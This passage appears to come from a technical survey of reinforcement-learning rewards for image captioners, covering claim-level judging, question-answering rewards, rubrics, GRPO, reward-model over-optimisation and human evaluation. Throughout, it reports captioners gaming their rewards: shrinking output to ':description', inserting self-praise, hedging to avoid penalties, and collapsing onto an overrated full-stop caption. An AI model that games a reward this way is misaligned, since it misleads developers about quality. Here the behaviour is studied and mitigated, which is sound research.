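If the judge finds no differences, both formulas would divide by zero. Giving such captions the maximum reward could favour short, vague ones, so *ClaimDiff-RL* gives them a neutral reward but does not state its value. If that value were 0.5, an exact copy of a flawless Gemini caption would receive 0.5 under the actor-only reward, while a caption with ten differences and one false statement would receive 0.9.

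A captioner can also avoid definite errors by hedging, so the reward is multiplied by

$$e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\,n-n_{\text{free}})}$$

where $n$ is the number of hedges, such as "possibly" and "might be", and $n_{\text{free}}$ allows one for every 90 words. A program counts them from a list of phrases. The list includes "around" and "appears", so "a fence around the garden" might count as a hedge. Without the penalty, the relative-reward captioner used 1.75 hedges per 100 words, and with it 0.89, just below the free allowance.

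### An example with four differences

Suppose the photograph shows a café terrace, and the judge finds these differences:

| Aspect | New caption | Gemini's caption | Image | New caption's penalty | Gemini's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awning | green | red | red | 1.6 | 0 |
| Menu board | not mentioned | lists three soups | lists three soups | 1.25 | 0 |
| Chairs | four | five | four | 0 | 1.6 |
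| Tables | wooden | brown | wooden and brown | 0 | 0 |

The totals are $E_c=2.85$ and $E_s=1.6$, and $w_{\max}D=1.6\times4=6.4$. The relative reward is $0.5-0.5\times1.25/6.4=0.40$, and the actor-only reward is $1-2.85/6.4=0.55$. If the caption has 250 words and four hedges, two of them carry no penalty and the other two together multiply the reward by 0.82, which lowers the relative reward to 0.33.

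The next table shows how single changes to the caption would affect the rewards, without any hedging penalty.

| Change to the new caption | Relative | Actor-only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| "An awning", with no colour | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| "A red awning" | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Adds a bicycle that is there | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Adds a bicycle that is not there | 0.32 | 0.44 |

A caption that leaves out the colour receives a slightly higher reward than one that gets it wrong, but a much lower reward than one that gets it right. Under the relative reward, naming a colour increases the reward on average if the colour has more than a 20% chance of being correct.

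The bicycle helps explain why the two rewards produce different captions. Gemini's caption does not mention it, so a correct mention counts as an omission by Gemini and raises the relative reward. Mentioning the bicycle raises the expected relative reward if it is more than 45% likely to be there, whereas the threshold for the actor-only reward is 55%. The relative reward therefore encourages more detail, including more doubtful detail.

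### Comparing captions of the same image

The captioner learns from these rewards through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient that researchers first used for mathematical reasoning. For each image, the captioner samples a group of $N$ captions, eight in *ClaimDiff-RL*. In the version that Huang and colleagues give in *RubiCap*, the advantage of caption $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

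where "std" is the standard deviation. This advantage then enters the same clipped objective as in PPO. The group's average replaces PPO's value model, which saves memory, but every update needs several captions per image and a judgment of each.

This average includes the reward of the caption it is subtracted from, although a baseline should not depend on that caption. The effect is harmless because it multiplies the expected policy gradient by $1-1/N$, or 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction.

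Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 give the same advantages, so GRPO, like DiCO, can give noise in the judge's scores as much weight as a real difference. *ClaimDiff-RL* describes its rewards as normalised within each group, but its appendix mentions only subtracting the mean, so it may not have this problem.

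If all captions in a group have the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the captioner learns nothing from that image. Ties are probably more common with whole-number scores from 0 to 10 than with weighted errors.

### Shorter captions under a single score

For the central comparison, the same judge scored each caption from 0 to 10, either against Gemini's caption or with the image alone. All the captioners started from the same model and trained on the same 10,000 images with the same settings.

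The single scores quickly reduced hallucination, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more. Both effects were stronger when the judge did not have Gemini's caption. The relative reward kept captions longest and omissions low. The actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucination without a large rise in omissions.

A likely reason is that a judge detects false statements more easily than missing ones. In a separate test, Gemini checked the relative-reward captioner's output with and without a human-written caption as a reference. Without the reference, it found 36% fewer hallucinations and 45% fewer omissions in the same captions. If the judge often misses omissions, deleting a doubtful statement removes the risk of a hallucination while lowering the score little for the omission.

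The table gives F1 scores on CAPability, a benchmark that tests captions for both correctness and thoroughness. The average covers nine categories, four of which appear here.

| Training | Average | Objects | Counts | Spatial relations | Text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 81.2 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 95.4 |
| Single score, with Gemini's caption | 67.9 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 93.8 |
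| Single score, image only | 65.8 | 74.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 91.5 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 79.5 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 93.0 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 95.4 |

Counts and spatial relations account for about two thirds of the relative reward's gain. They also suit this method because a difference such as "four chairs" versus "five chairs" is easy to list and check. The actor-only reward did not improve the average, so checking individual claims was not enough by itself to make captions better on this benchmark.

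The comparison is not entirely fair to the single scores. Both of their prompts instructed the judge to "penalize hallucination more than omission" and not to reward length by itself. These instructions, rather than the use of a single number, may explain some of the shortening. The claim-based rewards also penalize a false statement more than an omission, but only by 28%, while the single-score prompts did not specify how much more. A prompt that weighted both errors equally would have been a better control.

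The developers also evaluated every captioner after 200 updates because performance fell with further training. The single-score captioners reached high rewards sooner, so an earlier stopping point might have suited them better.

Training on a single score can make captions shorter, longer or self-praising, depending on the judge's biases, and developers get little warning of this from the score alone. In *CapRL*, one judge model gave brief captions higher scores, and the captioner's output shrank until it was only ":description". When a different judge scored long captions higher, the captioner added passages unrelated to the image. Huang and colleagues trained small captioners on a 0–10 score that compared each caption with a reference. These captioners learned to produce self-praise, such as "It is absolutely clear and detailed", instead of describing the picture. One of them won only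 7.8% of comparisons with its own starting model.

### Trading hallucination against omission

Changing the severity weights makes the captioner bolder or more cautious. The developers trained the relative-reward captioner with three sets of weights, without the hedging penalty, and then counted errors on 160 images with human-written captions.

| Weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations per caption | Omissions per caption | Total |
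|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 2.67 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 2.36 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 2.24 |

With equal weights, a wrong colour receives the same penalty as a missing one, so guessing can't lower the captioner's score. This setting produced the most hallucinations and the fewest omissions. Switching to the default weights removed about two hallucinations for each omission it added.

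The effect of moving to the strongest weights is less certain. In the café example, the minimum chance of being right that makes naming the awning's colour worthwhile rises only from 20% to 23%, which seems too little to remove a sixth of the hallucinations. If errors occurred independently, each hallucination figure in the table would have a standard error of about 0.1, so chance could explain part of the difference. Each row also appears to come from a single training run.

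The strongest weights give the best total, but the total counts one omission as being as bad as one hallucination, so the table does not show which setting is best.

### How reliable are the error counts?

In this experiment, Gemini wrote both the captions that the captioner first imitated and the captions used for comparison during reinforcement learning. It also judged the captioner's output in training and counted the errors in the final test. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of mistake, training does not penalise that mistake and the test does not count it. The human-written captions in the final test reduce this problem because they can include details that Gemini would otherwise miss.

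Three experts audited about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% of them correct (standard error about two percentage points). But they checked only errors that Gemini had reported, so the audit does not measure how many errors it missed. Missed errors are more worrying than false reports when a captioner is trained against Gemini.

As a further check, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 counted errors in the same captions. The rank correlation between the two models' counts was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for omissions, which is moderate agreement at best. The paper concludes that its main findings do not depend on a single judge, but this goes beyond the evidence. GPT-5.2 checked captions from the starting model and the two claim-based captioners but not the single-score captioners, so it did not test the central comparison. The paper also reports only the correlations, not whether GPT-5.2 found fewer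 errors after training.

Agreement on hallucinations was 0.65 for the starting model's captions but about 0.45 for those of the two trained captioners. The paper attributes this to the remaining errors being subtler. Training may instead have removed the errors that Gemini can detect and left those it can't. People could distinguish these explanations by auditing whole captions, including the statements that Gemini accepted.

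Tests of answering questions about images give some evidence beyond Gemini's counts. Imitating Gemini's captions had lowered the original Qwen model's average on five benchmarks from 66.9 to 58.2. Training with the relative reward raised the average the most, to 63.5, which is still below the original model's. The two single scores raised it to 61.3 and 60.1, and the actor-only reward raised it to 60.7.

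### Rewarding captions for the questions they answer

*CapRL* avoids listing errors and measures whether a caption is useful. A language model that cannot see the image reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture. The reward is the share of correct answers:

$$R(c)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{answer}(c,q_k)=a_k\big]$$

Here $q_k$ is a question, $a_k$ is its correct answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the model's answer matches $a_k$ and 0 otherwise. If the caption mentions a red frisbee, the model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour. The idea goes back at least to *CapWAP* (2020), which trained a captioner by policy gradient on questions and answers. It started from a model trained on ordinary captions, since an untrained captioner would rarely earn a reward.

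A large vision-language model wrote the questions for *CapRL*, and a small one filtered them, keeping a question only if it answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This removes questions that need no picture, such as one about the colour of a typical banana. It also removes questions about details that the small model cannot see, so the captioner earns no reward for describing them.

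Training on about 75,000 images raised a three-billion-parameter captioner's average score from 39.9 to 48.3, matching a 72-billion-parameter model. That test, like the reward, has a language model answer questions from captions, so it favours captioners trained with this reward. Training other models on the captions gives stronger evidence. With the same images, a model trained on *CapRL* captions averaged 58.7 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 56.7 for one trained on ShareGPT4V captions.

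The reward has no term for a false statement that none of the questions touches. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, found that as training on such a reward continued, the reward kept rising while correctness fell. They add a second reward for correctness:

$$R(c,I)=\alpha R_{\text{complete}}(c,I)+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{correct}}(c,I)$$

The completeness reward is again the share of questions that a model can answer from the caption, but four different models write the questions to cover more of the image. For correctness, the method splits the caption into statements, and a judge that sees the image scores up to five of them. Tang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which in the printed formula gives correctness 95% of the weight. They say the value is low because hallucinations are rare, an explanation that would make more sense if 0.05 were the weight for correctness.

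Their ablation shows what each reward does alone. The table gives results for charts (ChartQA) and for images containing text (OCRBench).

| Reward | Questions answered, charts | Correctness, charts | Questions answered, text | Correctness, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
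| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Training on correctness alone made captions much less useful for questions about text, which is consistent with the captioner avoiding errors by saying less. It is less clear that saying more adds errors. Training on completeness alone lowered correctness by only 0.4 points for text and raised it for charts. *CapRL*'s captioner was also only slightly less correct than its starting model, by 0.9 points across nine datasets.

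Another limitation is that the correctness judge, Qwen3-VL-2B, is the model the captioner started from, so the two may share mistakes. Five statements are also a small sample of a long caption.

### Pass-or-fail criteria for each image

Huang and colleagues use a different checklist, or rubric, for each image. Five vision-language models describe the image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compares their captions with one from the captioner being trained. It treats a detail as correct if at least three of the five mention it, then writes criteria for what the captioner missed or got wrong. For a photograph of a cake, one criterion might require the caption to include the words written on the cake.

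Each criterion has a weight $w_m$ of 3 for a critical failure, 2 for an important gap or 1 for a minor fault. During training, a language model checks each new caption against the list, with $y_m=1$ for a pass and 0 for a failure. The reward is

$$G(c,I)=\frac{\sum_m w_m y_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

A caption that meets criteria with weights 3 and 1 but fails one with weight 2 scores $4/6=0.67$. Unlike a score out of ten, this method gives no direct credit for a sentence that praises the caption.

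The criteria stay fixed after Gemini writes them, and the model that applies them is not given the image. If the captioner mentions a dog that isn't in the image, its score may not drop unless a criterion covers dogs. *ClaimDiff-RL* can catch the error because its judge compares every new caption with the image, but this requires more compute per update.

With GPT-4.1 as judge, the seven-billion-parameter rubric-trained captioner beat its starting model in 70.8% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues also had the starting model rewrite its captions to satisfy the same rubrics, then trained it to imitate the results. That captioner won 65.8%, so the rubrics provided much of the benefit even without reinforcement learning. Among three-billion-parameter models, the rubric-trained captioner beat *CapRL*'s in about 60% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues also found that *CapRL*'s captioner often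 ended its captions with a remark about how well the description would help a text-only model answer questions.

The table compares what each method can miss.

| Method | What earns a reward | Errors that can go unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Few and minor errors among the listed differences | False statements that Gemini's caption shares |
| *CapRL* | Correct answers to questions | False statements that no question covers |
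| *CCCaption* | Correct answers and supported statements | Statements outside the sample, and mistakes that the judge shares |
| *RubiCap* | Criteria that the caption meets | New errors that no criterion covers |

### Replacing human preference with a model's checks

Unlike human preference pairs, these methods show the developer which claim, question or criterion lowered the reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* also lets the developer change the penalty for each kind of error without collecting new data.

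Automatic checks are also cheap. Huang and colleagues spent about $628, or 1.3 cents per image, on captions and rubrics for 50,000 images. They estimate that a detailed human caption costs $5 to $10. The rubrics cost less per image than the 30 cents Sun and colleagues paid for each human comparison.

Scoring claim by claim loses evidence about which errors matter to readers. *ClaimDiff-RL* treats false statements as worse than omissions, and omissions as worse than faults of style, because its developers wrote that order into the prompt. A reader might accept a wrong shade of blue but give up on a long, tedious caption.

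In *ClaimDiff-RL*, people wrote the captions for the 160 test images and audited Gemini's labels, but the paper reports no test in which people chose between captions. It describes the method as a way to build detailed rewards at scale, not a replacement for human evaluation. Showing people captions from the three weight settings would be an inexpensive way to find out how many omissions they would accept to avoid one hallucination. Huang and colleagues did run a human study of their own captioner and report that the experts they recruited ranked it above all the alternatives.

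## Over-optimising against a learned score

Training a captioner on a learned score raises that score, whether it comes from a model of human ratings, from CLIP or from a judge that lists errors. Developers usually check the score on ordinary captions, where it may agree well with human judgments. But training makes the highest-scoring captions more probable, including any that the score overrates. Overrated captions that were too rare to show up in the check can therefore come to dominate the captioner's output.

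### One overrated caption

Suppose a reward model predicts ratings between 0 and 1, and a captioner can produce only four captions for the photograph of the dog, one of which is just a full stop. If tuning reaches the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty, each caption's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

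| Caption | True rating | Learned score | Starting probability | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a brown dog sitting on a sidewalk | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0 |
| a dog on a sidewalk | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0 |
| a cat on a sidewalk | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1 |
| **Mean learned score** | | | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
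| **Mean true rating** | | | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0 |

This reward model would pass most ordinary tests. It ranks the three real captions correctly, and its scores for them are off by at most 0.20. The full stop makes up only 5% of the starting captioner's output, so a set of rated captions might not contain one.

With $\beta=0.2$, tuning helps because the cat caption loses nearly all its probability, which outweighs the full stop's rise from 0.05 to 0.18. With $\beta=0.05$, the cat caption has almost no probability left to lose, so probability mainly shifts among the other three captions, which the score ranks wrongly. The full stop scores only 0.05 higher than the best caption, but this lead multiplies its odds against that caption by $e^{0.05/0.05}=e$, or about 2.7. The mean true rating peaks at 0.66 near $\beta=0.2$ and falls as $\beta$ decreases further, while the learned score keeps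 rising, so a developer who watches only the learned score will miss the decline.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern systematically, using language models that follow written instructions. Because human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a small reward model and tracked the large one's score, which they call the gold score.

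They optimised in two ways: reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning, where the gain is $b\,d$. If $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the reinforcement learning peak comes at $d=2.7$ with a gain of 1.4. If $b$ is 0.4, the peak comes at $d=4.5$ with a gain of 1.8. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$ in reinforcement learning, so they allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Enlarging the model in training from 1.2 to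 6 billion parameters hardly changed the amount of over-optimisation.

Random error in the score cannot by itself explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, average quality rises by half a point for each extra point of learned score and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, as in the full stop example.

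A reward model's accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to how it will behave on outputs optimised for its score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. Their accuracy on held-out data differed by about a percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of them widened the disagreement.

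More data delays the fall, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain $\Delta$ in a simplified model:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a stored output is relevant to a new prompt. If $p=0.01$ and $K$ is large, the gain is at most 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 3.9 with 100,000. The limit also suggests that $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because optimising further adds risk without enough information to support it.

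Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons of text, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The curve $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gain far better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. It fitted about as well as $\log M$, which was slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. The practical advice is the same under either of these two curves.

All these measurements use one reward model as the ground truth for evaluating another, so they miss any error that both models share. They also miss any difference between the captions raters choose and the captions readers need.

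### Over-optimisation under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human ones. With a weak KL constraint, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and then declined.

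The same study also tested IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs' implied rewards. IPO over-optimised less than DPO, which is consistent with DPO's loss always favouring a larger gap. Larger models also over-optimised less. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied rewards predicted which version wrote the better summaries.

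This happens because preference pairs leave unrated outputs almost unconstrained, as the dog example showed. Suppose two raters disagree about captions A and B, which started out equally probable, and nobody has rated caption C. A captioner that gives A and B half the probability each has the lowest possible DPO loss. A captioner that gives A and B equal but tiny probabilities, and nearly all the probability to C, has the same loss. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and a third method all moved substantial probability to outputs absent from the data.

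Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied which answers gain probability when the preferred answer loses it. They trained language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

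Their explanation is that the update depends on the difference between the network's internal vectors for the two answers. If the answers are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point towards something unrelated or opposite. This could be a problem for caption pairs that differ by one corrected word, like those in RLHF-V. Training on those corrections still reduced hallucination, so any such effect did not outweigh the benefit.

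A fall in the preferred answer's probability is not always harmful. The lost probability can move to an equally good paraphrase, and Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries at first improved as the preferred answer's probability fell. *DPO-Shift* (2025) observes the fall on test data too. A developer therefore cannot tell from the probabilities of the stored pairs whether the captioner has improved, and needs to read the captions it now writes.

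### Evidence from models that handle images

Captioning papers have reported several such failures: the same empty caption for every image, repetitive captions under CLIP-Score, and increasing omissions when a judge gives a single score. These failures show that training on a learned score can make captions worse, but the papers do not provide curves of human ratings comparable to Gao and colleagues' gold-score curves.

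Recent work on other tasks suggests the problem is general. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on safety questions about images and under deliberately flawed rewards. It sorts exploits by whether they affect the model's decision, its use of evidence or the form of its answer.

In image generation, the reward model scores a picture for a given text, the reverse of captioning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training on every kind of reward it tests produces pictures with unrealistic artefacts that still score highly. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), late training inserted people who did not belong in the picture and made the style more like animation. A picture with an extra person is still plausible, so a check for broken output would not catch this failure.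 The equivalent in captioning would be a fluent sentence about something absent from the image.

### What the restraints prevent and cost

Developers can limit how far the captioner moves, limit what can earn a reward, improve the score, or stop training before quality falls.

| Restraint | What it prevents | Main cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Large moves from the starting captioner | Slows good changes too | Text models, mixed |
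| Retained cross-entropy term | Loss of probability for reference captions | Keeps teaching the references' faults | Captions, fails at high reward weights |
| Training only on rated captions | Rewards for captions nobody has rated | No penalty for new mistakes | Captions, with human judges |
| Ill-formed captions as negatives | High scores for known kinds of nonsense | Collecting failures and retraining | Captions, automatic scores |
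| Several reward models | Exploiting an error that one model makes alone | Computing several scores | Text models, partial success |
| Fresh human labels | Exploiting the same error in every round | New annotation each round | Text models, simulated labels |
| Early stopping | Further decline | Gives up later gains, needs a trusted measure | Captions and text models |

A KL penalty protects best against outputs that start out extremely improbable, so it would block long gibberish much more effectively than a short, fairly common fault. Moving all the probability to the full stop in the example adds only $\log 20$, or 3.0 units, of KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings that a text reward model overrated. The best one was long gibberish, so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 units while raising the average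 reward by less than 0.03.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. A model could then earn a very high average reward by producing hugely overrated outputs so rarely that the KL divergence stays near zero. The two reward models they examined seemed to have lighter tails. A predicted rating between 0 and 1 cannot have enormous errors, but it can still mislead, as the four-caption example shows.

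In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) could prevent over-optimisation with the penalty alone, but only at a weight that considerably reduced performance. The comparison of DiCO with SCST in captioning is more encouraging. DiCO's loss keeps the captioner near its starting point, and DiCO avoided the collapse seen when SCST used the same evaluator.

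A **retained cross-entropy term** penalises any loss of probability for a reference caption, but it sets no fixed limit on how much probability a bad caption can gain. Suppose the brown-dog caption is the only reference, and the captioner maximises that caption's log-probability plus $\alpha$ times the mean learned score. Up to $\alpha=20$, the best solution gives the reference all the probability. Above that, the reference gets only $20/\alpha$ and the full stop gets the rest, which is 80% at $\alpha=100$. The threshold is the reciprocal of the full stop's 0.05 lead in learned score, so a more overrated caption would start to gain probability at a smaller $\alpha$.

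This matches Sharma and colleagues' tests, where the captioner collapsed at a high reward weight despite the cross-entropy term. The term also has some theoretical support. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) relates it to training against a pessimistic reward model, which still fits the comparisons but gives low scores to the current model's outputs. In Razin and colleagues' refusal test, however, removing the pairs with the most similar answers worked better than adding a cross-entropy term.

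Sharma and colleagues' off-policy method, which trains only on rated captions, has the best direct evidence of any restraint discussed here, because people preferred its captions to the starting model's. DPO also trains only on rated outputs but still over-optimises, so the restriction is not enough by itself. The off-policy objective penalises moving probability from a well-rated caption to an unrated one. DPO may not penalise the same move if the rejected caption loses a larger share of its own probability. The off-policy method still needs its cross-entropy term to discourage new mistakes.

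Training the reward model on ill-formed captions as negatives removes the flaw instead of limiting how far the captioner can exploit it. If this lowered the full stop's score from 0.95 to 0 and left the other scores unchanged, the mean true rating at $\beta=0.05$ would be 0.96 instead of 0.45. With the faulty score, no value of $\beta$ gives a mean true rating above 0.66.

Real captioners can produce many more than four captions, so training may replace the full stop with another overrated caption. Self-Cap and the grammar score of Cho and colleagues both prevented most of the nonsense that CLIP-Score had rewarded, but each targeted kinds of failure its developers already knew about. The text-to-image study of artefacts had similar success by adding a separate artefact score to the reward. None of these negatives would teach a reward model to reject a fluent caption that mentions a bicycle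 when the image doesn't contain one.

**Several reward models.** If a second reward model scored the full stop at 0.30 and agreed about the rest, using the lower of the two scores would also raise the mean true rating to 0.96. Coste and colleagues tested this worst-case rule with five reward models, along with a rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(c,I)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}r_i(c,I)-\lambda\,\text{Var}\big(r_1(c,I),\dots,r_k(c,I)\big)$$

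Here $k$ is the number of reward models and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Both rules prevented over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, they also needed a KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got less favourable results. Training against an ensemble of five reward models produced better summaries than training against a single one, especially when each member was pretrained separately. But the members often made the same errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. A captioner can similarly avoid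 errors by omitting details.

Reward models trained on pairs also need a common scale before their lowest score can be used, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring, and building one with separately pretrained members takes far more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes less demanding versions that share most of a network or average several networks into one, though models that share more may also make more of the same errors.

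**Fresh human labels.** New labels can correct the score on the captions that training has begun to favour. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds of labelling divide the same total distance $d$ equally, and $a$ and $b$ stay constant, the final gain rises by $b\,d\log k$. With $b=0.5$ and $d=2.7$, four rounds would add 1.9. This estimate is optimistic because the formula breaks down for very short rounds.

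Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a larger reward model supplying the labels. Over-optimisation decreased, but for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Keeping the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original model discards useful training, but it was the safest choice because models that continued from their previous state often failed to recover from early damage.

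For captioning, this probably makes a few labels on the current captioner's strangest outputs more useful than many labels on ordinary captions. Aouad and colleagues' slow growth with data does not contradict this, because their theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowing the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection for later work. In the four-caption example, one human rating of the full stop would reveal the error, though a real reward model might need more examples to learn from it.

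**Early stopping on a separate measure.** Stopping near the peak can preserve most of the gain available from a flawed score, which is 0.66 in the example. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes, for image generation, that stopping before a collapse leaves its cause in place. The measure has to be separate because, in the results of Rafailov and colleagues, DPO's own loss did not show which version was best. To stop early enough, developers have to test the model several times within the first pass through the data.

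A measure that shares the reward's errors will show the decline too late or not at all. When Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, they found less over-optimisation than when they used an independent language model as judge. This is a reason not to rely on PAC-Score to detect the decline in a captioner trained on CLIP-Score, and even Moratelli and colleagues' reference-based rule uses CLIP. Human ratings at each checkpoint would be safer, and they could also supply the fresh labels for the next reward model if later tests use different images.

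## Which captions people prefer, and how well that is measured

Human ratings are the best check on a captioner trained against a learned score, but they have errors too. Raters differ in how much weight they give to accuracy, detail, length and style. Most can also see the image, unlike some of the people who depend on captions.

### Scoring accuracy and coverage separately

In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) evaluated captions for 500 COCO photographs, each with one human caption and captions from four models. Every caption received a score from 1 to 5 for precision (how accurate it is) and another for recall (how much of the important content it covers). The overall score, THumB, averages the two and subtracts penalties for poor fluency, wordiness and inappropriate language about people.

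| Source of captions | Precision | Recall | THumB | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

The human captions lead on both scores, and their lead over the best model is larger for recall. CIDEr, however, ranks the human captions next to last. In one photograph, water from a broken fire hydrant creates a rainbow. Two model captions that omit the rainbow score 139.2 and 205.2 on CIDEr, while the human caption that mentions it scores 120.5.

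Fluency barely affected the ranking, with an average penalty of 0.01 points, because these captioners already wrote fluent English. A reward still needs to account for fluency, since training on CLIP-Score alone produced gibberish.

The balance between precision and recall matters much more. For a photograph of an otter with two frisbees, Kasai and colleagues would give "there is something on something" 5 for precision and 1 for recall, and "A dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" 3 for precision and 5 for recall. With equal weights, the first caption averages 3 and the second 4. If precision has weight $w$ and recall has $1-w$, the vague caption scores $1+4w$ and the specific one $5-2w$, so the vague caption scores higher when $w$ exceeds two thirds.

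THumB doesn't show what balance of accuracy and coverage readers want, because nobody chose a preferred caption and Kasai and colleagues decided to weight the two qualities equally. They note that coverage may matter more on social media, where captions need to be engaging.

### Votes on long captions

In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two detailed captions. This worked better than the 1-to-5 ratings the researchers tried first, because most captions covered the main content and annotators could not agree on exact grades.

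The captions came from 14 vision-language models and from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long human descriptions. Between October 2024 and February 2025, more than ten graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors, cast 6,522 votes on pairs of captions. They did not know who or what had written each caption, and spent an average of 142 seconds on each pair. The platform more often compared models whose relative rank was still uncertain, and a Bradley-Terry model converted the votes into ratings.

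The table gives these ratings for some of the models, along with the results of their direct comparisons with human captions.

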